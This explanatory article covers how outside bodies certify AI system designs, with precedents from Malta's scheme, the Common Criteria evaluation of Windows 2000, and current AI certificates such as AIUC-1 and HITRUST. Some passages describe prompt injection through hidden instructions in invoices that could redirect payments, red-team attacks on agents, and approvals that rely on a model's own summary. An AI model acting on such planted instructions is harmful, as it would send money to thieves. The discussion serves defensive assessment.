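# Safety certification of other companies' AI architectures: how such a service would work, and its precedents

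## What it means to certify an AI architecture

Safety certification of an AI architecture is a service in which an outside body examines the design of another company's AI system and issues a certificate if the design meets stated requirements. The design includes the trained model, whose behavior comes from data rather than from rules engineers wrote, and the way the developer trained it. It also includes the software around the model: tools, memory, permissions, filters, monitors and the steps at which a person must approve an action. Aviation authorities and product-safety laboratories have certified machines for generations. AI certification is much newer, and it is still unclear what a certificate could credibly establish.

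To apply, a developer pays a fee, submits design documents and records of its own tests, and gives the examiners some access to the working system. It receives the examiners' findings and, if the system passes, a certificate that lists the system's version, the requirements it met, the conditions of use and an expiry date.

In April 2026 Malta's environment ministry received the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Mark of Credit* (2026) for a project called the Smart Utilities AI Pilot. The authority is a state agency that certifies technology products. The mark is for "Assessment Level 1" and is valid from 1 January to 31 December 2026. It does not show whether the ministry's other AI systems are sound, or whether this one will still be sound in 2027.

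### Who assesses, and what they do

The common vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It uses "conformity assessment" as the general term for demonstrating that an object fulfills specified requirements. The object can be a product, a process, a person or an organization. The standard's examples also include "design", so the vocabulary allows for certifying an architecture itself.

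The developer carries out a first-party assessment itself. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the object being assessed, such as a bank that examines an AI system before buying it. The standard also counts consumer groups as second parties, along with regulators who enforce consumer protection law. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. An assessment by a hired outsider is still first-party if the outsider acts on the developer's behalf and under its control. An outside red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) is therefore doing first-party work if the developer dictates its tasks and reporting.

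Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. Testing means determining a characteristic of the agent by a set procedure, such as running several thousand refund requests through it and counting the improper payments. Inspection means examining the agent and deciding, often by professional judgment, whether it meets requirements. For example, an engineer might read the permission settings to decide whether the agent could reach the payment system without approval. In an audit, auditors gather records and evaluate them against requirements set in advance, such as a rule that a person must sign off on every refund above a limit.

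*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that testing and inspection produce information on which somebody may later base an attestation, but do not include one. Certification is an attestation by a third party, a formal statement that its examination has shown the requirements to be met. When the developer issues the statement about its own product, it is called a "declaration". In accreditation, an accreditation body attests that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work, which is not direct evidence about any AI system.

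Carnahan and Phelps write that a supplier's declaration generally suits cases where nonconforming products would do little harm or can be dealt with through penalties and recalls. This is one argument for outside certification of the more capable AI models, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it up.

ISO/IEC also distinguish verification from validation. Verification confirms that a claim about results already obtained is true, while validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A certifier can verify that the refund agent rejected all 500 fraudulent requests last month, but can only validate the claim that it will reject the frauds people invent next year. Under the standard, a statement of conformity is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

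### Three things people call the architecture

A request to certify "the architecture" may concern the trained model and its training method, the software around the model, or the developer's controls, such as its release procedure, security rules and incident handling. Strictly, those controls belong to the company and not to the system's design, but people confuse them with it, partly because certificates exist for nearly everything related to an AI system. CSIRO's *RAI Certification*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, says a responsible-AI certificate can cover systems, components, development processes, developers, operators and whole organizations.

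A certificate for the refund agent's model might rest on tests in which people tried to talk it into improper payments and mostly failed. Another shop could run the same model in software with a higher payment limit and no human approval. The model would be no easier to persuade, but each success would cost the shop far more, and the tests did not measure that loss.

A certificate for the software can be stronger in some respects. If ordinary code caps every refund at $50, the cap holds whatever text the model produces, though it does not stop the agent from misleading customers. Some safeguards in the software also depend on a model. A monitor may itself be a trained model. A human approver may see only the agent's summary of the action it proposes, which makes the approval about as reliable as the summary. Safeguards like these require evidence about the models as well as the software.

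A certificate for the developer's controls is a kind of management-system certificate. Auditors check a company's documented policies against a standard, then check that the company follows them. This helps customers assess a supplier, but a developer can follow its release procedure exactly and still ship a model with a fault that the procedure included no check for.

A standard can fail its purpose by covering only part of a product. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a standard for electrically safe coffee pots that covers the cord but leaves out the heating element. A buyer of AI likewise needs to know which part the certifier examined. That is hard to establish when one company trains the model, another builds the agent and a third puts it to work. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, found no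 well-developed scheme for determining who is responsible for what in such chains, or where a certifier should turn to verify a given claim.

### The stages of the service

Most certification services go through the same stages. Malta designed one of the earliest such services for AI, a voluntary national certificate. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019), a consultation document for the certificate, describe the stages in some detail.

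A company first applies for certification and agrees with the certifier on the exact version, configuration and conditions of use that the certificate will cover. In Malta, the applicant files a form, a justification for seeking the certificate and a "blueprint" that describes the system's features and behaviors. The authority also looks into the reputation of the applicant and its main shareholders.

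The requirements come next, and both sides need to know them before the examination begins. They can be detailed or general. Carnahan and Phelps advise certifiers to prefer performance standards (the pipe withstands a given pressure) to design standards (the pipe is copper, of a given gauge), because design standards get in the way of innovation. This advice is hard to apply to an architecture. A design requirement might be that a person approves every large refund. A performance requirement, such as fewer than one improper refund in 100,000, leaves the developer free to choose how to meet it, but someone has to be able to demonstrate that the system does.

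Specialists examine the system by reading its documents, testing it and inspecting its parts. Malta splits this work between its authority and a systems auditor. The authority reviews the documents first and, if satisfied, sends a letter of intent that may list unresolved problems. The applicant then hires an auditor from a public register, who must be independent and have suitable experience with the technology.

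People who did not carry out the examination should decide whether to certify. An examiner who has spent months with a developer's engineers may find it hard to fail their system, and someone reading the evidence for the first time is more likely to notice a gap in it. In the Maltese scheme, the auditor gives an opinion and the authority decides, after checking whether the applicant has dealt with the problems listed in the letter and whether the system has changed since.

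The certificate records the outcome and its scope. Under Malta's guidelines, a certificate is full or conditional, lasts two years and is listed in a public register that shows what the authority certified.

The certifier conducts surveillance for as long as the certificate is valid, repeating some of its checks, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority requires certificate holders to get its approval before making some material changes, but only to report others. In the United States, federal rules require certifiers of radio transmitters to obtain samples from suppliers or the market, check them again and report every year.

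### Neighboring services

A consultant helps a developer build a safer system, while a certifier must be in a position to refuse that system a certificate. A firm that recommends a filter and then certifies it is judging its own advice, so it is not impartial, even if the advice was good.

Capability evaluation can be confused with certification because both involve testing models. An evaluation measures what a model can do, such as the share of a set of hacking tasks it completes, but sets no pass mark. It becomes part of a certification when a stated requirement specifies what the developer must do based on the result, such as running any model above a certain score without internet access, and a third party attests that the developer has complied.

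Businesses do not always keep these services apart. Upstarts Media (2025) reported that AIUC, a startup that wants to use insurance to make AI safer, would likely offer a mix of auditing, testing, managed services and a marketplace. The auditing is a step toward certification, but the managed services could work against it if AIUC ends up assessing systems it helps run.

### Who would want a certificate

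Business customers are the obvious audience for a certificate, because few of them can examine an AI system themselves. A certificate would let them set a minimum safety standard for suppliers and compare offers, provided that certificates are based on comparable requirements.

Investors would use certification to check a company's technical claims. The Maltese authority made that case for its earlier certificates for blockchain companies. According to the news site Lovin Malta, it argued that certified firms could prove to investors and consumers that their technology works as promised and has passed security testing. That was a generous reading, as the authority's later AI guidelines refer only to meeting "reasonable standards" for a system's stated purposes and features.

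An insurer could require a certificate for cover, or charge certificate holders less. When Upstarts Media asked startup founders about AIUC's version of this idea, their responses ranged from optimism to a complaint about a "new racket" that startups would have to pay for.

Regulators have a different difficulty because they often lack the technical staff to write detailed rules and check compliance. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. Unlike the Maltese certificate, which is voluntary, certification under such a scheme would be a condition of doing business.

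A developer may want a certificate to help defend itself in court. Freedman, an advocate of voluntary certification, told MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, that a certified developer facing a negligence claim could point to the certificate as evidence that it had met a standard of care. This may turn out to be developers' strongest reason to seek certification, but it means the certificate is most useful to them after something has gone wrong, when everyone else has most reason to doubt it.

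These uses depend on each other. The Schwartz Reisman Institute observed that certifiers and developers invest only when they expect demand, and in 2024 it judged AI certification "almost ready but not running yet".

### Where the idea came from

Malta's 2019 scheme for certifying AI has a fair claim to be the first national one, and the Maltese authority announced it as the first. After a review, Malta put a new, risk-based assessment framework out for consultation, according to the OECD's *AI Certification Programme*, an entry in a database of government AI initiatives.

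People worried about far more powerful AI were meanwhile discussing whether safety researchers could sell something similar. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for debate about how to do the most good, *An ML safety insurance company* floated a "Safe AI" stamp that companies would buy from a strong safety team. Its author was unconvinced, because the public might not care much about safety and a rival with far lower standards would probably start selling stamps too. The worry about rivals has held up better, since business customers, insurers and courts can all create demand for a certificate that consumers ignore. The author preferred a variant in which the safety team also insures the companies it approves, starting with self-driving cars and discrimination claims. The author saw that this variant would fail in the worst cases, since after a global catastrophe there would be nobody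 to sue and no payment could cover the harm. AIUC's business resembles the variant, though for ordinary commercial risks.

Certification was never the stated plan of Aligned AI, an Oxford company sometimes mentioned in this connection. EA Forum's *Aligned AI* entry describes a benefit corporation, launched in February 2022, that set out to reduce existential risk through "value extrapolation", which means getting an AI to carry human values correctly from one context to another. In *We’re Aligned AI, AMA*, a question-and-answer session, co-founder Armstrong said the goal was to build solutions and distribute them to the developers of powerful AI. In the discussion under Armstrong's *Why I’m co-founding Aligned AI* (2022), readers suggested a broader package that would also cover bias and privacy, so that companies would have to let in fewer outsiders, and the company agreed. In September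 2023, Kahn's *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough* reported that the company's research had produced a claimed advance in AI safety, based on a high score in a video game.

In that 2022 discussion, Armstrong was asked how anyone would know that the problem was solved, a question any certifier would also face. He answered that one must understand the algorithm's internals and prove theorems about it, not just look at its behavior. Pressed further, he settled for a combination of evidence: the method succeeds wherever full testing is possible, sound theory covers the extreme cases, attempts to break the method fail, and inspection of the model's internals finds what the theory predicts. His questioner replied that much of this list still amounted to selecting for behavior that people approve of, and doubted that the theory was within reach.

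Two other posts came closer to a business plan or a policy. Ho's *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (2023) suggested selling test software to companies that deploy language models, and guessed that risk and compliance would eventually account for a mid to high single-digit percentage of all AI spending. The proposal covers testing but not attestation. *Independent AGI Safety Companies* asked governments to fund firms that would design, test and certify guardrails for advanced AI but never build advanced AI, at a cost of $1–3 billion a year. Certification before deployment would be mandatory worldwide by 2030. Barring the firms from building advanced AI removes one conflict of interest, but they would still have another because they would certify guardrails they had designed. The post drew no comments, and no government appears to have founded such a company.

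Legislators have taken the idea further than the forums did. A California bill, SB 813, proposed shielding developers from tort liability if they meet the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. Connecticut enacted a pilot in 2026. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that the Connecticut law lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five private verification bodies, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it from liability.

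## Deciding what is under review

A developer that relies on a certificate in court has to show that the certificate covers the system that caused the harm. Whether it does depends on the scope the developer and certifier agreed on at the outset, including who would use the system and which dangers counted. Computer security has a well-documented precedent in the Common Criteria, a shared standard that governments have used since the late 1990s to evaluate products such as operating systems, firewalls and chips.

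### How the Common Criteria draw a boundary

The current edition, Common Criteria (2022), calls the thing under review the "target of evaluation". The target may be a whole product, part of one, or several products together. A laboratory can evaluate a database without the software that people use to connect to it, as long as nobody presents the result as an evaluation of the whole product. The boundary also applies to settings. An operating system can run in many configurations, and the evaluation covers only those that the target's official guidance allows.

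The developer describes the target in a document called a security target, which names the assets to protect and the threats to them. The document also separates the protective measures the product must provide from those the customer's surroundings must provide, such as a locked server room or trained staff. Evaluators check the first group and take the second for granted, without any testing. A developer may not assume anything about how the product itself behaves, because the evaluation is supposed to establish that.

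Without this division an evaluation might never end, but the division also lets the developer pass easily by assigning a difficult threat to the surroundings. Evaluators can object to unrealistic assumptions, but the standard does not cover how someone decides which threats matter.

A protection profile partly solves this problem. A group of customers or experts writes one set of requirements for a type of product, and developers write security targets that conform to it, so buyers can compare rival products. *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), a blog post about the scheme, noted that profiles were optional, took independent groups a lot of work, and had probably not caught on as their designers expected.

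### What the levels grade

The best-known part of Common Criteria is its seven evaluation assurance levels. Each level adds evidence for evaluators to examine or makes the examination stricter (Common Criteria, 2022).

| Level | Official name | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Tests against the specification and a search for publicly known weaknesses, possible without the developer's help |
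| EAL2 | Structurally tested | A basic design description, the developer's test results and an analysis of weaknesses |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage and controls against tampering during development |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A more detailed design and access to the implementation, such as source code |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | A design description in partly formal notation and a structure that is easier to analyze |
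| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model of selected security policies |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | More extensive formal analysis and independent confirmation of all the developer's test results |

None of these levels determines what the product has to do. Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* gives the example of a program that very reliably paints the screen red. The program could earn EAL4 and still be useless to a buyer who needs a black screen.

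The level depends a little on the product as well as on the examination. From EAL2 upward, evaluators must show that the product resists attackers of a stated strength, which rises from "basic" at EAL2 to "high" at EAL6. A product that a beginner could break should therefore fail at EAL4. But the product only has to resist the threats listed in the security target, in the operating environment assumed there.

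### The Windows 2000 certificate

Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in October 2002, after spending three years and millions of dollars, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002). Microsoft (2002) announced it as the highest certification any operating system had achieved for the "broadest set of real world scenarios".

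Microsoft's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) covers only three editions of Windows, each with Service Pack 3 and one named fix, on eight models of Compaq and Dell computer. It leaves out e-mail services, web-based applications, firewall functions and the service that issues digital certificates. It assumes that administrators are neither careless nor hostile, that users cooperate "in a benign environment", and that any other system communicating with Windows is under the same management and follows the same security rules. The last assumption excludes ordinary use of the internet, which was the source of a large share of attacks on Windows.

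Even the official documents were inconsistent about whether users could be trusted. *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), issued a week after the date on the security target by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US scheme, stated that users were not expected to be trustworthy and might try to get around the controls. A buyer worried about dishonest employees would have found conflicting answers. Science Applications International Corporation, whose laboratory evaluated Windows, had also prepared the security target for Microsoft, so the evaluators were not assessing the boundary as outsiders.

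Shapiro, who researched secure operating systems at Johns Hopkins University, mostly criticized the protection profile. It was meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against accidental or casual breaches. In practice, he wrote, this meant keeping the computer off the internet, not running e-mail and installing software only from developers the user trusted completely. The sec-certs catalog lists the profile, *Controlled Access Protection Profile, Version 1.d*, at EAL3, so Microsoft had gone one level higher than required. Shapiro thought the extra work mostly gave buyers more confidence that Windows met inadequate requirements. He conceded that no more complete profile for operating systems existed at the time.

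Shapiro was less convincing about the examination itself. He claimed that an EAL4 evaluation need not look at the software at all, while a press release from Microsoft (2002) credited the laboratory with "exhaustive testing at the source-code level". The National Information Assurance Partnership described something in between, with evaluators running Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations and then writing their own tests, partly for areas they thought Microsoft had neglected. The evaluators did examine the system, but in a setting few customers had.

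Customers had to create that environment themselves. Microsoft's *Chapter 3. Administering Windows 2000 Security* told administrators to make sure that their environment met the assumptions. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* warned that the recommended settings were meant for achieving certification and that customers should test them thoroughly before using them. A customer who changed a setting because it broke something could end up outside the certificate's scope without noticing.

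A mailing-list discussion from that week was titled *Windows 2000 declared secure*, which shows how people read the news. In it, Shapiro (2002) blamed some of the confusion on "grade inflation". He thought the people behind the Common Criteria feared that assurance would look impossibly difficult, so they modestly exaggerated how effective each level was.

### What the US and the EU do now

The United States has since dropped the levels as the basis for evaluating commercial products. NIAP now requires a product to conform exactly to one of its approved protection profiles. The developer cannot leave out a requirement or widen the evaluation beyond the profile, so the seller has much less say over what is evaluated. The profile can also set out specific checks for each security function, so two laboratories should do much the same work. However, the evaluation does not cover an unusual feature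 until somebody writes requirements for it, which would be a serious drawback for AI products that gain new tools every few months.

The European Union kept a grade in its Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, which has applied since February 2025 and issues certificates at two levels, "substantial" and "high". The level depends on how thoroughly evaluators looked for vulnerabilities. The standard search at EAL2 or EAL3 falls under "substantial", and the standard search at EAL4 or above falls under "high". Buyers could misread "high" as they misread EAL4, because they still cannot tell from the grade which threats the developer left out.

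### A scope statement for an AI agent

The following example is invented. A software company sells an agent that reads invoices and can issue payments of up to $10,000. A second model checks each payment, and a person must approve any payment above $2,000. The company and a certifier might agree on this scope:

| Item | Scope |
|---|---|
| Product | Invoice agent, release 3.2, in its standard configuration |
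| Agent model | One dated version of a model from an outside AI laboratory, with version 14 of the company's instructions |
| Checker model | One dated version of a model from a different laboratory; it sees the original invoice, the purchase order and the proposed payment |
| Tools | Reading the invoice inbox, looking up purchase orders and supplier records, submitting payments |
| Permissions | No changes to supplier records; ordinary code in the payment service blocks any single payment above $10,000 |
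| Human approval | For each payment above $2,000, with the original invoice on the screen |
| Users | The customer's trained finance staff; suppliers can only send invoices |
| Threats | Mistakes by either model, false invoices, and invoices with hidden instructions to the models |
| Assumptions | Supplier records are correct at installation, staff do not collude with suppliers, and approvers read the invoice |
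| Exclusions | Foreign currencies, the chat interface, the customer's own network, the laboratories' internal security, and the company's other products |

The line on threats matters most. An agent that reads invoices has to read documents written by strangers. If the company were allowed to assume that all suppliers are honest, the certificate would have the same weakness as the Windows one. A certifier should reject that assumption, however thorough the tests are.

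The weakest assumption is that approvers read the invoice. The design depends on them as a safeguard, but they work for the customers, so the certifier cannot test them all. Existing AI certification has a similar gap. HITRUST, an organization that certifies information security, divides AI systems into a platform layer that supplies the model, an application layer, and a usage layer where people work with the application. Its AI security certification covers the first two, and it planned to put requirements for the usage layer into a later version of its general framework. A certificate with that boundary could cover the approval screen but not whether approvers look at it before clicking.

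Suppose the company now lets the agent update suppliers' bank details. The models and payment limits stay the same, but hidden text in one invoice could redirect a supplier's future payments to a thief, and no person would review those below $2,000. This change falls outside the scope because the certifier examined an agent that could not alter supplier records.

Or suppose the laboratory retires the agent's model and the company switches to its successor. A diagram of the system would look the same. The new model may well read invoices better, but the certifier tested the old one, and nobody has yet shown how the new one reacts to hidden instructions. The certificate's terms should specify how much of the examination the certifier has to repeat. Adding a supplier through the normal procedure, by contrast, uses the certified system without changing it.

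### Four errors that a correct review can leave

A certifier could competently examine everything in that table and still leave a buyer with a false impression. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the AI auditing institute AVERI, calls this an abstraction error, which means treating a partial or simplified object of review as enough to judge the overall risk, and describes four forms of it.

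The first is to review only the most visible or best-behaved system. AI developers keep many versions, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. The invoice company might run a special version for one large customer with a limit of $250,000 and no checker. The certificate for release 3.2 would be accurate, but it would mislead anyone who took it as an assessment of how the company builds agents.

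Configuration drift is harder to see because the product keeps its name. A developer can change the instructions, filters, data sources or tool access without changing the model. A customer with a backlog in December might raise the approval threshold from $2,000 to $9,000 and forget to lower it. A certifier can also review the wrong configuration from the start by examining a test installation whose settings differ from those in use.

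Parts that are safe alone can also be unsafe together. Suppose the agent and the checker each miss one false invoice in 100 when tested alone. If their misses are independent, the pair misses one in 10,000. But both models read the same document, and a trick that works on one may well work on the other. If the checker misses half of the false invoices that the agent misses, the pair misses one in 200, which is 50 times as many. Only a test of the two together would reveal this. Testing a model alone can also overstate the risk, as Brundage and colleagues point out, because strong controls around a model with worrying tendencies may keep the risk low.

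Under the Common Criteria, evaluators can assess a product composed of separately evaluated parts, with additional requirements for the combination. A certifier of AI systems would likewise need to assess how the agent, the checker and the payment service work together, even if each already had its own certificate.

The last error is to find a developer's product secure and overlook weak protection elsewhere, such as around its model weights or training systems. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters, monitors and usage limits that the certifier examined. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen. The invoice company holds no weights, but someone who broke into the server that sends out its new releases could remove the $10,000 limit for every customer at once.

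### One system or the whole company

Brundage and colleagues conclude from these errors that auditors should treat the whole company as the most important level of analysis. They want auditors to examine its models and systems, its computing hardware and how it uses that hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes decisions and how. Hardware records could reveal a large undisclosed training run. Interviews could show that staff cut corners, which would be a reason to trust the company's documents less. The argument is strongest for frontier developers, because a model can do harm through theft or internal use before it has any customers, and a product certificate would not cover that harm.

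The case for a narrow scope is that people can check the resulting claims. A certifier can establish whether the payment service blocks a payment of $10,001. The claim "This company manages its risks well" has no comparable test and will be out of date after a reorganization. Rigorous review also tends to require a narrower scope. Common Criteria says that EAL7 is practical only for products with tightly focused security functions that suit extensive formal analysis. Even the AVERI proposal says that a company-wide view is hard to achieve, and its AI Assurance Levels begin with a short audit of one system.

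For a certificate of an architecture, the narrow scope is better, as long as the seller does not set it alone. The buyer of an invoice agent needs to know about that agent, and a statement about the whole company would be too general to help. The examination should still cover facts about the company that the product depends on, such as how its release server works, because the payment limit is only as reliable as the process that delivers it.

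A certifier can also examine some parts inside the boundary more closely than others. Common Criteria allows evaluators to examine different parts of a product at different depths, on top of requirements that apply to the whole. The code that blocks large payments is short, so it could get the strictest examination, while the models get extensive testing, which cannot prove as much.

A company that trains frontier models also needs the wider review, by auditors who can ask about systems that are not for sale. That review should be kept separate from the product certificate, because a buyer who saw a single favorable result could not tell whether it was based on tests of the product or on a good impression of the management.

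## The requirements, and the AI certificates already on sale

A buyer can learn little from a favorable result without knowing which requirements the certifier applied. Requirements for an AI product can cover how the company manages risk, how its engineers designed the product, or how well it performs. A pass means something different in each case, as the example of the invoice agent with the $10,000 payment limit shows.

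A risk-management requirement might oblige the company to list the ways the agent could pay the wrong person, make an employee responsible for each, and review the list before every release. A pass would mean that auditors had found the list, the names of the responsible employees, and records of the reviews. The list could still omit invoices that contain hidden instructions, and the agent could still follow those instructions.

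A design requirement might be that ordinary code blocks large payments and that the checker model receives the original invoice. A pass means examiners found these features in the design documents or, better, in the code and settings. Such features can rule out a whole class of failure, like a single payment of $50,000. They may do nothing to prevent failures that nobody foresaw when writing the requirements.

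A performance requirement might allow the agent and the checker together to miss at most five false invoices in a test set of 10,000. A pass means they stayed within that limit on those invoices. This result comes closest to what the buyer wants to know, but it stops applying once the company replaces a model. The company therefore also needs a rule for when to retest, which is a risk-management requirement.

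### Who sells what

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an organization's AI management system, the policies, roles and procedures it uses to govern AI. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that certifiers assess the management system, so the certificate does not attest to any person's competence. BSI, the British national standards body, is also a certifier, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* lists accreditations from American, Dutch and British bodies for its ISO/IEC 42001 work.

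The other services concern products. UL Solutions (2025), an American testing company, announced a certification service for AI products based on criteria called UL 3115. AIUC, the insurance startup, launched its AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents the same year. HITRUST certifies the security of AI systems already in use. BSI has offered an assessment of technical designs, and on 14 October 2026 it announced three more schemes (Biometric Update, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). They cover high-risk biometric systems, applications built on large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots), and how a developer manages a particular product's risks.

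The table's validity periods for ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 come from *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), an independent guide to the standard, and *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, a certificate holder.

| Service | Object and criteria | Examination | Validity | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organization's AI management system, with 38 listed controls to consider | Audit of policies, records and practice | Three years, with yearly surveillance | Whether a particular AI system is safe |
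| UL 3115 | One version of an AI product in one use; criteria include robustness, transparency, data handling and human oversight | Review of the developer's documents | No fixed period; surveillance and recertification | Other versions and uses |
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent; more than 50 controls in six areas | Audit of evidence, plus simulated attacks | 12 months, with tests at least every three months | Agents, tools and data outside the agreed scope |
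| HITRUST AI security | A deployed AI system; up to 44 requirements aimed at 13 threats | Outside assessors check the controls; HITRUST scores the results | One or two years when added to another HITRUST certificate | Bias, privacy, harm to individuals, users' behavior |
| BSI technical design assessment | A product's technical documentation; several AI standards | Document review, ending in a confirmation letter | None given | Dataset tests and an algorithm audit, which customers can add |
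| BSI biometric assessment (pilot) | High-risk biometric systems; the EU AI Act | Review of documents, quality management and, where applicable, model and datasets | None given | Formal approval under the Act, until BSI has the legal status to grant it |
| BSI LLM performance | A finished application; measures such as correctness and toxicity | Tests | None given | The developer's risk management |
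| BSI AI risk management | One product, model, module or system; a US framework (NIST's) and ISO/IEC 23894 | Assessment of how the developer identifies and controls risks | None given | Any assessment the law requires |

A buyer offered one of the BSI results would have to ask how long it stays valid.

### What the examiners look at

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organization decides which of its AI systems the management system covers and must justify including or excluding each of the 38 controls. Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate for quite different systems and controls. The certificate still distinguishes its holders from many other firms. BSI's own research, cited by Biometric Update, found that only a quarter of business leaders had a formal AI governance program and that 28 percent knew what data sources went into their AI models.

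UL 3115 applies to the product, but UL does not test the product. Slone, the company's chief scientist, says in UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026) that UL currently works entirely from documents that customers submit. Yet the launch announcement referred to "testing and assessments", and Slone says in the same interview that "we test how a system responds under different conditions". Most likely, UL reviews records of tests the developer ran. Those records can be good evidence, but a buyer who sees a UL mark on an AI product may well assume that a laboratory tried to make it fail, as laboratories do with electrical appliances.

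UL wrote the criteria itself, in UL 3115. This is an "outline of investigation", which UL uses for technology that has no established UL standard yet. Slone presents this as an advantage because UL can revise an outline quickly. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* describes the criteria as "horizontal", meaning they apply to many kinds of product, alongside each product's existing safety standards. Criteria that have to suit both a robot vacuum cleaner and a surgical aid cannot be very specific about either, so a lot depends on how the examiners interpret them for the intended use.

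BSI's technical design assessment sounds closest to certifying an architecture. In April 2025 BSI's *AI Technical Design Assessment* page offered a review of technical documentation against several AI standards. By September 2026 the same page advertised a different service, so a buyer should check whether the design review is still available. The service now advertised, described in BSI's *AI Performance*, uses measures from international standards to verify a manufacturer's claims about performance, bias and robustness, so a manufacturer that claims little will find it easy to pass.

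The new BSI scheme for LLM applications tests the finished product, including the customer's own data, instructions and filters. Its measures suit chatbots and summarizing tools, and include whether answers are correct, fit the facts and the question, and are free of toxic content. The measures cover text but not actions, so an invoice agent could do well on all of them and still send money to the wrong account. The customer receives an evaluation with strengths and areas for improvement, and Biometric Update mentions no certificate or pass mark.

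AIUC-1 combines a review of documents with tests of the agent. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first auditing firm authorized to assess applicants, describes the steps. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the applicant's policies and safeguards and help the applicant close them. They then attack the agent, for instance with prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the agent reads), and look for data leaks and unsafe use of tools. An auditor then evaluates the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. Most organizations finish in four to eight weeks. Sensiba, another auditing firm, adds that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. Both firms sell these audits, but if their descriptions are right, AIUC-1 examines the running system much more closely than UL's document review does.

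AIUC wrote its *Response to Consultation* for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response applies the requirements to an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. The evidence includes the settings that control which tools the agent can use, limits on the number or size of transactions, and records of its tool calls. A tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorized actions, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its job. Human approval of sensitive actions is only a supplemental control, so certified refund agents may differ in whether a large refund needs a person's approval.

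The vendor also has a lot of say over the scope. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an analysis by a cybersecurity executive, notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data, much as Microsoft could choose the setting for its Windows evaluation. Zeltser also warns that a vendor can meet some of the safety and society requirements, which cover harmful outputs and misuse, with documents alone. Schellman lists third-party testing under safety, so a buyer should ask which of these requirements the tests covered. Zeltser still considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents.

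HITRUST comes closest to a list of design requirements for the software around a model. Applicants have to give a generative model no more access than it needs, filter its inputs and outputs, control changes to its tools, and allow people to intervene. A rule-based system has to meet 27 requirements, a predictive model 36 and a generative model 41, with a few more if the training data or the model itself is confidential.

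A system can pass even if some of its safeguards are weak. For the more demanding version of its AI assessment, HITRUST (2024) set a minimum average score of 62 across the AI requirements, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. For the invoice agent, excellent record-keeping could in principle offset weak filtering of hidden instructions.

HITRUST also distinguishes security from safety, which buyers could easily miss. It defines AI safety as ensuring that the system does not harm individuals, and lists it among the risks the certificate does not address.

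### Certifying the process or the outcome

Issuers disagree about how much a well-run process proves. HITRUST's *AI Trust Requires More Than AI Ambition* argues that governance "does not prove that an AI system is secure", because a policy can commit a company to responsible AI without anyone examining the system. This is a fair criticism of relying on ISO/IEC 42001 alone, though it also helps HITRUST sell a rival certificate. HITRUST's *Robust AI System Security Assurance* goes too far in claiming that HITRUST certification "proves AI systems are secure in practice". Assessors mostly check that safeguards exist and work as intended, which is better evidence than a policy but doesn't show that the system has withstood attacks.

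HITRUST publishes two figures, but neither shows whether its AI certification prevents breaches. It reports that 99.62 percent of the environments it has certified were free of breaches. That figure covers its certificates in general and has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many breaches the certified companies would have had without certification. HITRUST also reports, after reviewing 4,761 articles about threats, that its AI requirements cover more than 97 percent of adversarial techniques. This is the share of techniques for which HITRUST has a relevant requirement, and it does not measure how often the safeguards stop an attack.

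UL is more careful. Slone says that UL's role is not to declare AI "safe" broadly, and that certification does not mean a product is free of risk. AIUC likewise leaves it to the financial institution to decide whether a deployment's remaining risk is acceptable. These limits are sensible, but the product names suggest a broader assurance. UL sells an "AI safety certification", and most customers will see the mark without reading the interview.

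There is still a good case for certifying a company's processes. A test on 1,000 invoices may never trigger a fault that occurs once in 100,000, while a company that investigates near misses has some chance of finding it before it costs much. Management requirements also cover changes the company has not made yet. But a process certificate does not replace evidence about the product.

### Why software safety standards fit trained models badly

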